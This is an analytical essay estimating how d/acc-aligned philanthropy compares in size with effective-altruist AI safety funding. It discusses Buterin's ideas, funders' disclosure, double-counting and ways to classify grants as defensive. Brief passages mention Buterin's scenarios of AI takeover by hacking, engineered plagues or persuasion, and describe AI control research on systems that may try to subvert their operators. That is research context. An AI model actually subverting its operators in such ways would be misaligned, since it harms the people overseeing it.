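# Estimating how d/acc-aligned funding compares in size with effective-altruist AI safety funding

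## The two groups of donors and why their size is hard to compare

Private donors pay for a good part of the research and advocacy that aim to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing a catastrophe. Many of the larger donors came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Their biggest grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. A newer set of donors, some of whom got rich from cryptocurrency, gives in the name of d/acc, a programme for speeding up technology that protects people without concentrating power. Adding up what each group gives in a year is hard because some gifts belong to both groups and the law lets many donors report nothing.

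### Where d/acc came from

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out the idea of d/acc in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. A month earlier, the investor Marc Andreessen had published a "techno-optimist manifesto" that called for faster building and blamed an ideology of stagnation for holding it back. According to Big Think, Buterin meant the name d/acc as a response to rival philosophies in the technology world.

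Buterin shared most of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology. He noted that life expectancy rose over the last century despite the dips during the world wars, and concluded that delaying technology by even a decade does great harm. But he disagreed with Andreessen about steering, and wanted people to choose which technologies to speed up based on whether they make it easier to defend or to attack. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades in which worry about the climate drove engineers and governments to work on them. He doubted that the pursuit of profit alone would have achieved this.

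The reasoning behind that test is partly political. Buterin argues that Switzerland can leave most power to its cantons largely because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, someone takes power as a protector and tends to keep it. This is why the "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential", which here means advancing some technologies faster than others. Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc* (January 2025), gives the full phrase as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

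He divides defence into four areas:

- **Physical defence.** Buterin cares less about missile shields than about infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, since he expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.
- **Biological defence.** This means air filtering, germ-killing ultraviolet light, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that local laboratories can make quickly from open designs.
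- **Cyber defence.** Here everyone can agree who the attacker is, as when a thief empties a digital wallet. The tools include hardened operating systems and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.
- **Information defence.** This covers scams, false claims and other cases where people dispute who is attacking whom. One of his favourite examples is Community Notes, the system on Twitter that shows readers a correction when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

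The boundaries of d/acc are unclear, as Buterin admits. In his 2023 essay, he granted that critics could accuse him of shoehorning when he classed software for finding consensus as defence. In 2025 he added a second axis, running from "survive" to "thrive", with brain-computer interfaces, research on ageing and solar power among his examples. This complicates estimates of d/acc funding, because a grant for brain-computer interfaces fits the later version of d/acc, yet few people would call it defence.

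Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants to speed up all technological progress, and Buterin describes d/acc as a more selective subspecies of it. He disagrees with e/acc about weapons, because enthusiasm for military technology seems to assume that the dominant power will reliably be one of the good guys, and about AI, which he sees as a new kind of mind that could overtake ours. He doesn't think spreading the technology among many owners solves the problem, because if attack is easier than defence, there is still a risk of catastrophe and a risk that one protector takes over permanently. He noted in 2025 that some people who call themselves d/acc describe their own focus as offence, so a donor's use of the term is poor evidence of what the money funds.

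Buterin objects to the usual proposals for regulating AI because they concentrate power. Licensing schemes restrict advanced AI to fewer developers, and one plan would have a multinational consortium build the most advanced systems. He ran nine social media polls that asked people to choose between a ten-year delay for everyone and a single body monopolising advanced AI with a ten-year head start. Respondents preferred the delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven of them. The polls were small and the respondents selected themselves, so the results are weak evidence of public opinion, but they do show what worries the people around him.

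d/acc does not rule out slowing AI down. Critics from the AI safety community told Buterin that if AI with general human abilities is three years away, there is no time to build all these defences first. He called this the most compelling argument against his essay. In *d/acc* he proposed legal liability in response, chiefly for the people who use an AI system, but also for the companies that offer or develop it and perhaps for the owners of any equipment it hijacks. If he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would accept a "soft pause", in which industrial AI hardware would stop running unless three international bodies signed a renewal every week. This would let the world cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He sees both measures as temporary ways to gain time to build the defences.

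In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute credited the first essay with bringing together ideas that people often see as in tension. That seems right, and it is one reason d/acc donors are not a clearly defined group.

### Effective altruism and the funder it produced

The introductory essay *Effective altruism in depth* presents effective altruism as both research into which problems matter most and how best to solve them, and a movement of people who act on the findings. According to *What is effective altruism?*, an introduction on the movement's online forum, scholars at Oxford University formalised it. Effective altruism's central factual claim is that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. If so, the choice of what to fund matters more than almost anything else a donor decides,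 and effective altruists put a lot of effort into ranking causes.

Coefficient Giving ranks causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little other philanthropists spend on it) and tractability (how much extra money would help). Catastrophic risk from AI scores well on the first two for anyone who thinks the risk is real. Coefficient Giving (2025) also argues that competing frontier companies invest too little in safety, because they gain from more capable systems immediately, while the dangers are uncertain, distant and fall on other people. The organisation dates its first work in the field to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and says it jumpstarted the field. This is its own assessment, but few other donors were funding such work then.

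The money comes mainly from Cari Tuna, a former journalist, and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving* traces their interest to Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* and dates their foundation, Good Ventures, to 2011. Good Ventures then formed a partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell, which was named the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising*, the couple has given more than $4 billion through it. That total includes grants for global health, animal welfare and the effective altruism community as well as AI safety, so it should not be compared with other funders' AI grants.

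Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. For most of its history its staff had worked almost entirely for Good Ventures, and many outsiders thought the two were the same organisation. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) attributes the change mainly to its growing work for other donors, and also to people confusing Open Philanthropy with better-known organisations. Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million on its advice in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time of the announcement. The Chronicle reports that most of the outside money has gone to global health.

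When Coefficient Giving took its new name, it also turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can join. Each fund's page names only the contributors who agree to be named and shows the fund's own featured grants, whereas the old website had one central database. A grant from Coefficient Giving may therefore no longer come entirely from Tuna and Moskovitz. Part of it could come from a donor whose fortune is in cryptocurrency, and the website might not show this.

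### What counts as AI safety funding

AI safety funding means donations intended to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, such as losing control of very capable systems, or people using those systems to cause mass casualties or seize power. It includes funding for technical research, policy work, public advocacy, and training people for any of these. It excludes grants that deal only with fairness, privacy or jobs, which have their own funders. It also excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, because that money isn't donated.

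The definition depends on the donor's intention, which makes d/acc funding hard to classify. Buterin describes three ways an AI might take over the world: it hacks our computers, it creates a plague, or it persuades us to trust it or to distrust each other. He matches each with a branch of defence. A donor who pays for clean indoor air to guard against an AI-made plague is therefore funding AI safety, while a donor who buys the same equipment out of concern about influenza is not, and tax forms don't record the difference.

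### What donors have to disclose

How much US donors must disclose depends heavily on the legal form they use. A private foundation, usually funded by one family or company, must file a public return each year, Form 990-PF, which lists its grants and names its substantial contributors. A public charity, which raises money from many sources, files Form 990 and lists its larger grants to US organisations, but may keep its donors' names out of the public copy. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity from which a donor recommends grants, and the charity reports those grants as its own without saying who recommended them. A limited liability company, an ordinary private company that some wealthy people use for their giving, need not publish anything about its gifts.

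Someone abroad who sends cryptocurrency from a personal wallet files none of these forms. The public ledger shows the address and amount of the transfer, but no name or purpose.

Donors in either group can use any of these routes and can switch between them from year to year. A small figure in the public filings may mean that a donor gave little, or only that the donor chose a route that discloses less. A recipient's own tax return is sometimes a better guide, since a US charity has to report its total income even when it withholds its donors' names.

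### Why one gift can carry several labels

Buterin does not see effective altruists and d/acc donors as opponents. In *My techno-optimism*, he tells effective altruists that d/acc is a "re-branding" of their idea of differential technology development, with more weight on liberal and democratic values. The people he thanks for comments on the draft include Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and one of the largest donors to AI safety, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

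The confusion comes from treating four labels as a single way of classifying donors. "Effective altruist" and "d/acc" describe a donor's reasons, "crypto" describes where the money came from, and "defensive" describes what a grant pays for. Knowing one of these facts about a gift is not enough to determine the others.

Mixed cases are not rare. The FTX Future Fund gave away part of a cryptocurrency fortune for effective-altruist reasons in 2022, until the exchange behind it went bankrupt that November. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors made their money in software, funds work on detecting and responding to pandemics, which is clearly defensive. Balvi, which began with a windfall of Shiba Inu coins in 2021, funds much the same kind of work and requires its grantees to publish their results as open source. A count of defensive grants would include both Coefficient Giving and Balvi, but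 a count of crypto-derived money would include only Balvi of the two. Whether either belongs in a count of AI safety funding depends on what its donors had in mind.

In 2021 Buterin gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI and other technologies. The gift was clearly crypto money and arguably AI safety funding, but he made it two years before d/acc had a name. Whether it also belongs in a total for d/acc depends on whether earlier gifts can be classified by a donor's later views.

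## How an annual total is counted and where the figures come from

Even when nobody disputes which group a gift belongs to, different totals can all be right because they count different things. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion in giving for the year across all causes, including $157 million for technical AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a 2025 figure of $351 million because it adds security and fieldbuilding, which means training people and starting organisations. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of the field's funders, gives $409 million, the sum of two of Coefficient's public grant lists.

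### What "dollars per year" can mean

Funders commit money before they pay it, but at Coefficient Giving the gap is short. Under its *Grantmaking Process*, staff approve a grant and recommend it to whichever body holds the money, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, and that body runs its own legal checks before paying. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for a US non-profit and 76 days for a university abroad. More than 99.5 per cent of approved grants have eventually been paid. A Coefficient commitment will therefore almost certainly be paid, although the money for one made in December will often arrive the following year.

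The gap between commitments and payments is much wider at the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By late September 2026 it had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million, according to Inside Philanthropy reporting cited by Manifund. Counting commitments instead of payments therefore makes its total about four times as large. The foundation's goal of $1 billion within a year refers to approved agreements.

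Commitments are the more practical basis, since funders tend to announce them, while payments often become public only in a tax return many months later. The word can mislead, though, because in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, "formally committed" money is money that the recipient has already spent or signed a contract to spend, which differs from the amount the funder promised.

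Large grants often cover several years. In September 2026 Coefficient described a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. Together they add more than $138 million to 2026 if counted in full when promised, or about $58 million a year if spread evenly. The first method makes a year with large commitments look unusually high and can make the next year look like a sharp drop. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025 on the same definition. Counting the full value in the year of the commitment is still the better default, because it doesn't require guessing when each recipient will get or spend the money. Where the terms are public, the spread-out figure is worth including too.

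Some funders give in rounds that don't match calendar years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, closed its main 2026 round to applicants in April and published the results on 30 September. Three smaller rounds still had no results at the start of November. Lightcone Commons, a newer platform that distributes several donors' money, gives its donors two months to pay after they finalize their allocations. Its second round should close in mid-December, so donors could send much of the money they allocate in 2026 in February 2027. For these funders, the date of the final recommendation is the nearest equivalent of a commitment date.

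Figures for a year that hasn't finished are often targets, and actual giving can be higher or lower. SFF expected to distribute $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63.13 million. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no sign that it gave the money, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website. In March 2026 Coefficient's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September the organisation was on track to commit over $1 billion. An estimate for 2026 should therefore count completed and expected grants separately.

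The last choice is whether to count AI alone or all catastrophic risks, which matters especially here because d/acc treats protection against disease as one of its main branches. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Its biosecurity grants are additional and had passed $150 million by September. Manifund describes the same $1 billion as money for "catastrophic risks", so readers may wrongly assume it includes the biosecurity grants. Coefficient's total for all causes is about $2 billion for 2026, half of which goes to global health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to The Next Web (2026). Keeping AI and biosecurity in separate columns for both d/acc and effective-altruist funding lets readers add them later.

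### Taking out money that appears twice

Funders also give to one another, so a plain sum of their grants counts some dollars twice. The corrected total is

*N* = Σ *G*ᵢ − Σ *P*ᵢⱼ

*N* is the net total for the year. *G*ᵢ is the total funder *i* granted that year, and the first sum covers every funder on the list. *P*ᵢⱼ is the money that funder *i* granted to funder *j*, also on the list, and that *j* granted onward in the same year. Both funders' totals include that money, so subtracting the second sum removes one copy of it.

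A cruder rule would subtract every grant from one listed funder to another. This would remove too much when the receiving funder spends some of the money on its own staff or holds it until a later year.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says one of its past rounds distributed $21.29 million. That figure included $9.62 million in grants that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, had recommended. Tallinn had asked SFF to include them in its announcement. Adding the totals for both programmes would count those grants twice and give $30.91 million, although recipients got $21.29 million.

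BlueDot Impact, which runs courses for people who want to work on AI safety, is a harder case. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support (2024)* (2024) records an earlier grant of about $5 million over two years. In 2025 Coefficient promised BlueDot another $25.6 million over three years, all of which belongs in Coefficient's 2025 total. BlueDot gave out less than $10,000 in grants that year, so the overlap is practically zero, and the crude rule would wrongly remove the $25.6 million.

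BlueDot started granting at scale in 2026. It had given out $9.14 million by 1 November, which Manifund extrapolates to $11 million for the full year. Some of this presumably came from Coefficient's 2025 grant. Coefficient's 2026 total doesn't include that grant, so the money is counted twice only when someone adds the two years together. The amount is a guess. The 2025 grant makes up 36 per cent of the $71 million BlueDot has raised, so if BlueDot's own grants drew on all its money in proportion, about $4 million of the $11 million would be Coefficient's. Another overlap falls within 2026. In September Coefficient handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, with a grant to support it, and whatever BlueDot passes on from that grant before the end of the year belongs in *P*.

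Lightcone Commons owns none of the money it distributes. Evaluators rank the applicants, donors choose which evaluators to follow, and donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Its founder Oliver Habryka gave a tentative list of first-round donors in Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026):

- $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others brought $10 million
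- about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz
- at least $5 million from two anonymous donors
- about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pooled fund that grew out of effective altruism, and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, its spin-off
- about $300,000 from two individuals

That comes to roughly $24 million. By November the platform expected to grant about $45 million, so the launch list covers just over half of the round.

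How much of the $45 million to subtract depends on which other funders have their own row in the list. Manifund's table has a row for SFF but none for Tallinn, and SFF's figure doesn't include his Lightcone gift, so nothing needs subtracting for him. If a list had a row for all of Tallinn's giving, his money would have to come out of both the SFF and Lightcone figures. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund has no row, so its $2 million stays in. The LTFF does have a row, under the name of the fund that replaced it. Its managers closed it in August 2026 and, according to *Closing the LTFF*, moved nearly all its applications to Lightcone Commons. The row's $4 million for 2026 is based on what the LTFF had left when it closed, including the $2 million that went to Lightcone, so the table counts that $2 million twice.

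Moskovitz put $29.03 million into SFF's main 2026 round in addition to his Lightcone gift. Coefficient's billion probably covers only grants that its own staff recommended, so his gifts through the two platforms are probably extra money. If it includes them, they are counted twice. The table uses the worst case for each known overlap in Manifund's 2026 figures.

| Money that may appear twice in 2026 | Largest overlap |
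|---|---|
| Moskovitz's gifts through SFF, if also in Coefficient's total | $29.0 million |
| Coefficient's money regranted by BlueDot | $11 million |
| Moskovitz's gift through Lightcone Commons, if also in Coefficient's total | $5 million |
| Grants that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made through Manifund | $2.8 million |
| The LTFF's contribution to Lightcone Commons | $2 million |
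| Total | about $50 million |

Manifund's expected figures for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion. Manifund warns that some rows include the same money, but adds that this shouldn't substantially change the big-picture numbers. That is right on these figures, because removing the repeated money lowers the total by less than 3 per cent even in the worst case. There may be other overlaps, since Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors who could also give through another fund on the list, but nobody publishes enough to measure them.

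A bigger problem than the repeats is that one row can contain money from both groups of donors. SFF's 2026 round combined $34.10 million from Tallinn with $29.03 million from Moskovitz. Assigning the whole row to one group would misplace tens of millions of dollars, which might be a small error for Coefficient's group and a very large one for the other. Rows that pool several donors need to be split by donor before they are sorted into groups.

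Two of Lightcone's rules can cause smaller counting errors. Lightcone charges donors up to 5 per cent on top of their grants, so $45 million for recipients could cost the donors about $47 million. It also lets invited grantmakers pay a project early, then reimburses them from whatever the next round allocates to that project. Adding the early grants to the round's total counts that money twice.

### The compilations

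Manifund runs a website where donors fund AI safety projects, and it built the Bulletin for people looking for grants. Its staff collect figures one funder at a time from grant pages, job advertisements, forum posts and private messages. They revise the Bulletin often, and several entries changed between mid-October and 1 November 2026. The table covers 13 funders. A section at the end explains why others are left out, including the Future of Life Institute, which made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, and Nvidia, which has promised computing power rather than cash.

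The Bulletin marks its guesses in footnotes, which matter because the evidence for its figures varies so much. SFF's $35 million for 2025 comes from a published list of recommendations. The $100 million for Astralis Foundation, which pools money from European and other donors, comes from a job advertisement that is now only on a third-party website. Longview's $200 million for 2026 was an aim stated on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation starts from its statement in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, with more to come, but by November it hadn't published the list. The German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years, or between €7 million and €17 million a year, and the Bulletin enters about $10 million. Most of the 2025 column is based on grants that funders have listed or described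 after the fact, while much of the 2026 column is based on expected giving.

Manifund's other compilation, Trace, is a database of individual grants. When it launched in August 2026, it tracked $2.8 billion of AI safety funding across more than 4,500 grants, according to *Announcing Trace*. By 1 November it tracked $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants. The extra $700 million is the amount Manifund added to the database in those months, not the amount donors gave. The new records average well over $1 million each, compared with about $600,000 at launch, so a few very large grants or lump estimates probably account for much of the growth.

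Trace draws on more than 20 sources, including funders' grant lists, US tax returns, recipients' statements and an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website. Automated programs regularly collect data from most of these sources. Trace focuses on AI safety but also includes many animal welfare grants, which came with the data from Coefficient Giving and EA Funds. Manifund hasn't tried to make the animal welfare data complete. Where a funder publishes nothing, Manifund enters its best guess at the funder's giving as a lump sum labeled as an estimate. Software assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate.

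The lump sums can be large. Trace lists $47 million over the lifetime of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which JueYan Zhang runs to fill urgent gaps, and itemises 9 per cent of it. Manifund's two compilations also give different figures for this fund in 2026, with $25 million in Trace and $40 million in the Bulletin. The Bulletin's figure is what Manifund expects for the full year, based on private communications, and Trace's may cover only part of the year. An outsider could not check either figure grant by grant.

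Trace's main advantage is that anyone can download it, since Manifund has released the data without copyright restrictions. A user can relabel the grants, remove the estimates and look for pairs that need subtracting. The user also needs to check whether any gift was counted twice, once from the payer's list and again from the recipient's statement.

Before Trace, the usual method was to add up the public databases of the largest funds by year. A 2023 overview of AI safety funding, updated in January 2025 with 2024 data, did this for 2014 to 2024. It subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF to avoid counting them twice, and it counted multi-year grants in full at the start, which makes the annual totals jump around. Its chart leaves out most smaller funds, individual donors, universities and AI companies, though the text gives rough estimates for some of them. Large cryptocurrency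 gifts to two organisations are in a column called "Other", but the chart excludes Buterin's $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute. Excluding it is a sensible way to avoid making the other bars too small to read, but it omits the biggest crypto gift in the field. The overview has no figures for 2025 or 2026, so it is now mainly useful for history.

Vipul Naik's Donations List Website also predates Trace and supplies some of its data. At Naik's request, Manifund warns that the site's data is preliminary and not fully vetted. Because the warning covers the whole dataset, the site is better for finding overlooked gifts than for calculating a total.

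Most of these compilations depend on funders' own grant pages. Each of Coefficient's funds has a public database of the vast majority of its grants, and new entries usually appear within a few months, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Some entries combine several similar grants, so a count of entries understates the number of grants. Coefficient omits some grants for safety or privacy, and large recent grants can also be missing. Small funds' databases can be just as incomplete. The LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, while its public database lists 700 worth $30.6 million.

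### Totals that change after publication

A published total for a past year can still change, and for reasons other than late additions. In the second half of September 2026, the 2025 total for Coefficient's GCR (global catastrophic risk) Opportunities Fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, according to Manifund. Manifund infers that Coefficient changes the dates or categories of existing grants as well as adding new ones. If so, the missing $12 million may have moved to another year or fund, and someone who copied the list for one year or fund in mid-September and the list for another in October could count that money twice or miss it.

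SFF also changed the total for its main 2026 round, from the $64.58 million it announced on 30 September to $63.13 million by mid-October. Between those dates, it publicly withdrew one recommendation because of statements the recipient had made. The LTFF's recorded grants for 2026 rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million in two weeks, when seven grants from the first quarter appeared in the database.

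Researchers who study larger foundations face the same problem. Candid, a non-profit that collects grant data, advises in its *Grants data fact sheet* against assuming that the available data covers everything a funder gave, or that two years are comparable. The Gates Foundation's *Committed Grants* database also changes regularly, and the foundation directs anyone who wants the definitive list to its tax returns. Most of the funding compared here has no such list, partly because some of Coefficient's grants go through donor-advised funds. The practical answer is to date every total and take all the figures for one comparison from about the same week.

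### A baseline for the comparison

The Bulletin of 1 November 2026 is the best starting point for the effective-altruist side because it is recent, covers both years, and has footnotes that let a reader replace a weak figure without redoing the rest. Trace is better for checking individual grants, because its totals mix itemised records with lump estimates. Coefficient's own description of its 2026 commitments should replace the Bulletin's "catastrophic risks" label, and Coefficient's $351 million for 2025 should appear beside Manifund's $409 million. Manifund's figure includes the whole GCR Opportunities Fund, whose name and remit extend beyond AI.

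None of these compilations measures d/acc giving. Manifund chose the Bulletin's funders for their work on AI safety, and the Bulletin includes neither Buterin nor Balvi. Balvi isn't among Trace's listed sources either. Trace can include a grant for clean indoor air if Manifund already collects the funder's data, but the same grant from another donor will probably be missing. Adding up the defensive grants in Trace would therefore favour the effective-altruist side of the comparison.

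The compilations also sort money by funder, recipient and cause, but do not record how donors acquired their wealth or why they gave.

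## Deciding which donors and grants count as defensive

Anyone estimating d/acc giving therefore has to sort the donors and grants by hand, using the source of the donor's wealth, the donor's stated reasons, or what the grant pays for. All three methods give the same result for Buterin, which is probably why people treat them as interchangeable, but their results differ for Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

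### Where the money came from

A wealth test counts a gift if the donor made most of their fortune in cryptocurrency. Nobody has to judge motives, and the basic facts are usually public. The test includes Buterin's gifts but excludes Coefficient Giving's grants, because its main donors got rich from software.

Buterin's 2021 gift to FLI was so large that much of what the institute gives away today is presumably crypto money. The grant directory Granted AI lists one of its programmes as the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety. But Buterin doesn't pick the institute's grantees, and he has since distanced himself from its approach. A test based on the source of the wealth would still group an FLI grant for a media campaign with the gifts he chooses himself.

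Tallinn is the hardest donor to classify. He has held cryptocurrency as well as his Skype money, and there is no public breakdown of his wealth, so a researcher has to either count all his giving on one side or guess at a split.

The form of payment doesn't show whether a donor's money came from crypto either. Balvi's $15 million gift to the University of California San Diego arrived as USDC, a digital coin whose value tracks the dollar, and a payment firm exchanged it for dollars, according to UC San Diego. Someone who got rich from software could have bought USDC and given it the same way. If a crypto donor sells coins and gives dollars, the payment doesn't show where the money came from.

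Even with perfect information, the wealth test would measure crypto philanthropy rather than d/acc funding, and it would count the FTX Future Fund as d/acc.

### What reasons the donor gives

A reasons test counts a gift if the donor publicly explains it in d/acc terms, meaning protection combined with openness or with keeping control spread among many people. Buterin passes again, because he said he supported the San Diego institute to meet the world's need for more open-source research on airborne pathogens, and the university agreed to put the designs of any equipment developed with the money into the public domain. He made the gift before he published the essay that named d/acc. It makes sense to accept reasons that match d/acc even if the donor doesn't use the term, since otherwise the total would exclude Balvi's early giving just because it came before the essay.

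Coefficient Giving does not count as a defensive donor because it justifies its grants by how much catastrophe they might prevent and has no particular commitment to decentralisation. The Future of Life Institute does not count either. According to its *2025 Grants*, its largest listed grant that year went to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), which aims to lower the risks of very powerful AI through research and advocacy.

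Tallinn mostly does not qualify as a defensive donor. His priorities, as Manifund lists them, start with ways to restrict AI, such as speed limits, certification for data centres, liability laws, off-switches and committees with a veto. Buterin accepts some similar measures, but only to gain time. Tallinn also wants to fund constructive work, and a d/acc supporter could endorse much of it, including AI that helps people think and safety controls built into hardware.

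Tallinn's priorities also don't explain every grant he pays for. Assessors who recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) may support applications outside the funder's priorities and sometimes do, according to SFF text reproduced by Granted AI. SFF's "Freedom Track" isn't an easy way to find d/acc grants either. In the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the track's three largest recommendations are for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group PIBBSS, and the RAND Corporation's technology and security policy centre, all already established names in AI safety and policy. SFF warns that its assessors often crossed track boundaries that year, which makes the track totals less meaningful.

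Self-description is also an unreliable way to identify effective-altruist funders. Some AI safety funders reject the label, and others never had much to do with the movement. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds AI safety research, but most of its AI portfolio goes to beneficial uses and faster capabilities progress, according to Manifund. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme includes "bio-resilience" and "cyber-resilience", which match two of Buterin's four areas of defence, but the foundation doesn't present itself as a d/acc funder. It is safer to define the larger group as AI safety funders and to record separately which of them grew out of effective altruism.

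### What the grant pays for

Under a product test, a grant counts as defensive if its direct product protects people or systems against attack, disease or control by others, whoever the donor is. Of the three tests, this one best matches what d/acc supporters want more of. It also splits most funders' giving into defensive and non-defensive grants.

Most of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants count as defensive, but most of its AI policy grants don't. Tallinn's 2025 round through SFF included both kinds, with $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, which does advocacy. Most of Buterin's gifts count as defensive. Most of FLI's 2025 grants don't, since they paid for things like online videos about AI, a faith-based initiative in Utah and a fellowship for careers in European policy.

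Under a product test, Coefficient may be one of the largest funders of d/acc-style work because of its biosecurity grants, although it never uses the term. This complicates a comparison between the two groups of donors, since Coefficient could belong to both.

The test also takes far more effort to apply, because someone has to read every grant, and many descriptions are too short to settle the question. Three grants to SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, illustrate the problem. The first is clearly defensive. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.43 million for SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material, to scale up this work and develop early-warning systems. The second is harder to classify. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* (2024) describes $4 million over three years for an organisation that develops both technologies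 and policy proposals, and doesn't divide the money between them. The third, of $18,550, paid for a dashboard that tracks how well AI models do on biology tests, according to Open Philanthropy, and could count as biosecurity, AI safety or both.

The recipient's name can also mislead. Tallinn's money for SecureDNA goes through SecureBio, which received another $754,000 for itself in the same round. A list of grants by recipient would show about $2.25 million for SecureBio and nothing for SecureDNA. The funder's own categories are only a rough guide, since Open Philanthropy's category for risks from advanced AI includes a $2.32 million grant for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general.

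### Gitcoin's criteria

Some people inside the d/acc world have tried to write down what should qualify. Owocki (2026), in *The d/acc Ecosystem*, published by Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source projects around Ethereum, proposes to vet each project on three questions:

- Will the product work, given the technical approach and the team?
- If it succeeds, will it be defensive, or could attackers take it over?
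- Can it sustain itself, whether as a business, as a public good that needs permanent donations, or as a mixture?

These questions are meant for deciding what to fund, and only the one about defence helps with counting defensive funding. A grant for an air filter that never works still counts as defensive, as does a grant to a group that runs out of money a year later.

Owocki writes that nobody has comprehensively mapped d/acc or checked which projects deliver on their defensive claims and which are "acceleration wearing a defensive mask". He has some interest in describing this gap, because he wants a new body to do the mapping and direct the money, and he makes the case on the website of an organisation that could fill that role. He is probably right anyway, since Manifund's compilations have no d/acc category.

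Gitcoin's early map sorts projects by whether they are physical or digital and by whether they help people survive or thrive. Owocki would add energy as a third axis. He would also require two sentences for every type of project, saying what attack it defends against and how. Researchers could apply this rule to grants and leave out any for which they can't write the two sentences.

The rule alone won't settle what counts as defensive, because it can be applied very generously. Owocki counts community energy, local food production and mutual aid networks as defensive, on the grounds that they protect people if supply chains collapse or central infrastructure fails. By that standard, a large amount of ordinary community development would qualify, though most of its funders have never heard of d/acc.

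### When the same tool can protect and harm

Dual-use technology can both protect people and harm them. Owocki's examples are a deepfake detector, which someone could use to make better deepfakes, and a privacy tool, which could hide a criminal conspiracy.

The problem also arises outside software. Researchers at the San Diego institute study how long microbes survive in the air and how far they travel. Their findings should help engineers design safer buildings, but some of them could in principle help someone spread a disease deliberately. Germ-killing lamps are much harder to misuse. A count of defensive grants would normally treat the grants for this research and for the lamps alike, because both aim to protect people from airborne disease.

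AI safety research can also be hard to classify. Redwood Research helped develop AI control, a set of methods for getting useful work out of an AI system safely even if the system is trying to subvert its operators. These methods are defensive in a fairly literal sense, because they protect people from attack by a machine. But they also make it easier for a company to deploy powerful systems it doesn't fully trust, and they give the owner more control over the technology. Someone who supports d/acc mainly for its decentralisation could reasonably leave Redwood out of the d/acc total.

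The workable rule is to classify each grant by the main use its description gives at the time of the award, flag the dual-use cases, and report the total with and without them. A rule based on intentions would exclude very little, because almost every grantee intends to protect people. Results can't settle the question either, because they can take years to appear, long after the annual total is due.

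Some disagreements will remain under any rule. Buterin treats privacy as a form of defence, but a police officer might think a private messaging app protects the people she is trying to catch. They could agree on every fact about the app and still code it differently.

### Eight grants under the three tests

The table applies the tests to eight real grants, chosen to cover different funders and kinds of work. They are not a random sample, so their proportions can't be generalized to the field as a whole. The product test has two columns, one for each reading of the test. The narrow reading counts only grants that fund building or running something that protects people. The broad reading also counts research aimed at a method of protection.

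| Grant | Amount | Crypto fortune | d/acc reasons | Defensive product (narrow) | Defensive product (broad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balvi to UC San Diego, airborne disease | $15 million | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy to the University of Pretoria, far-UVC light | $754,525 | No | No | No | Yes |
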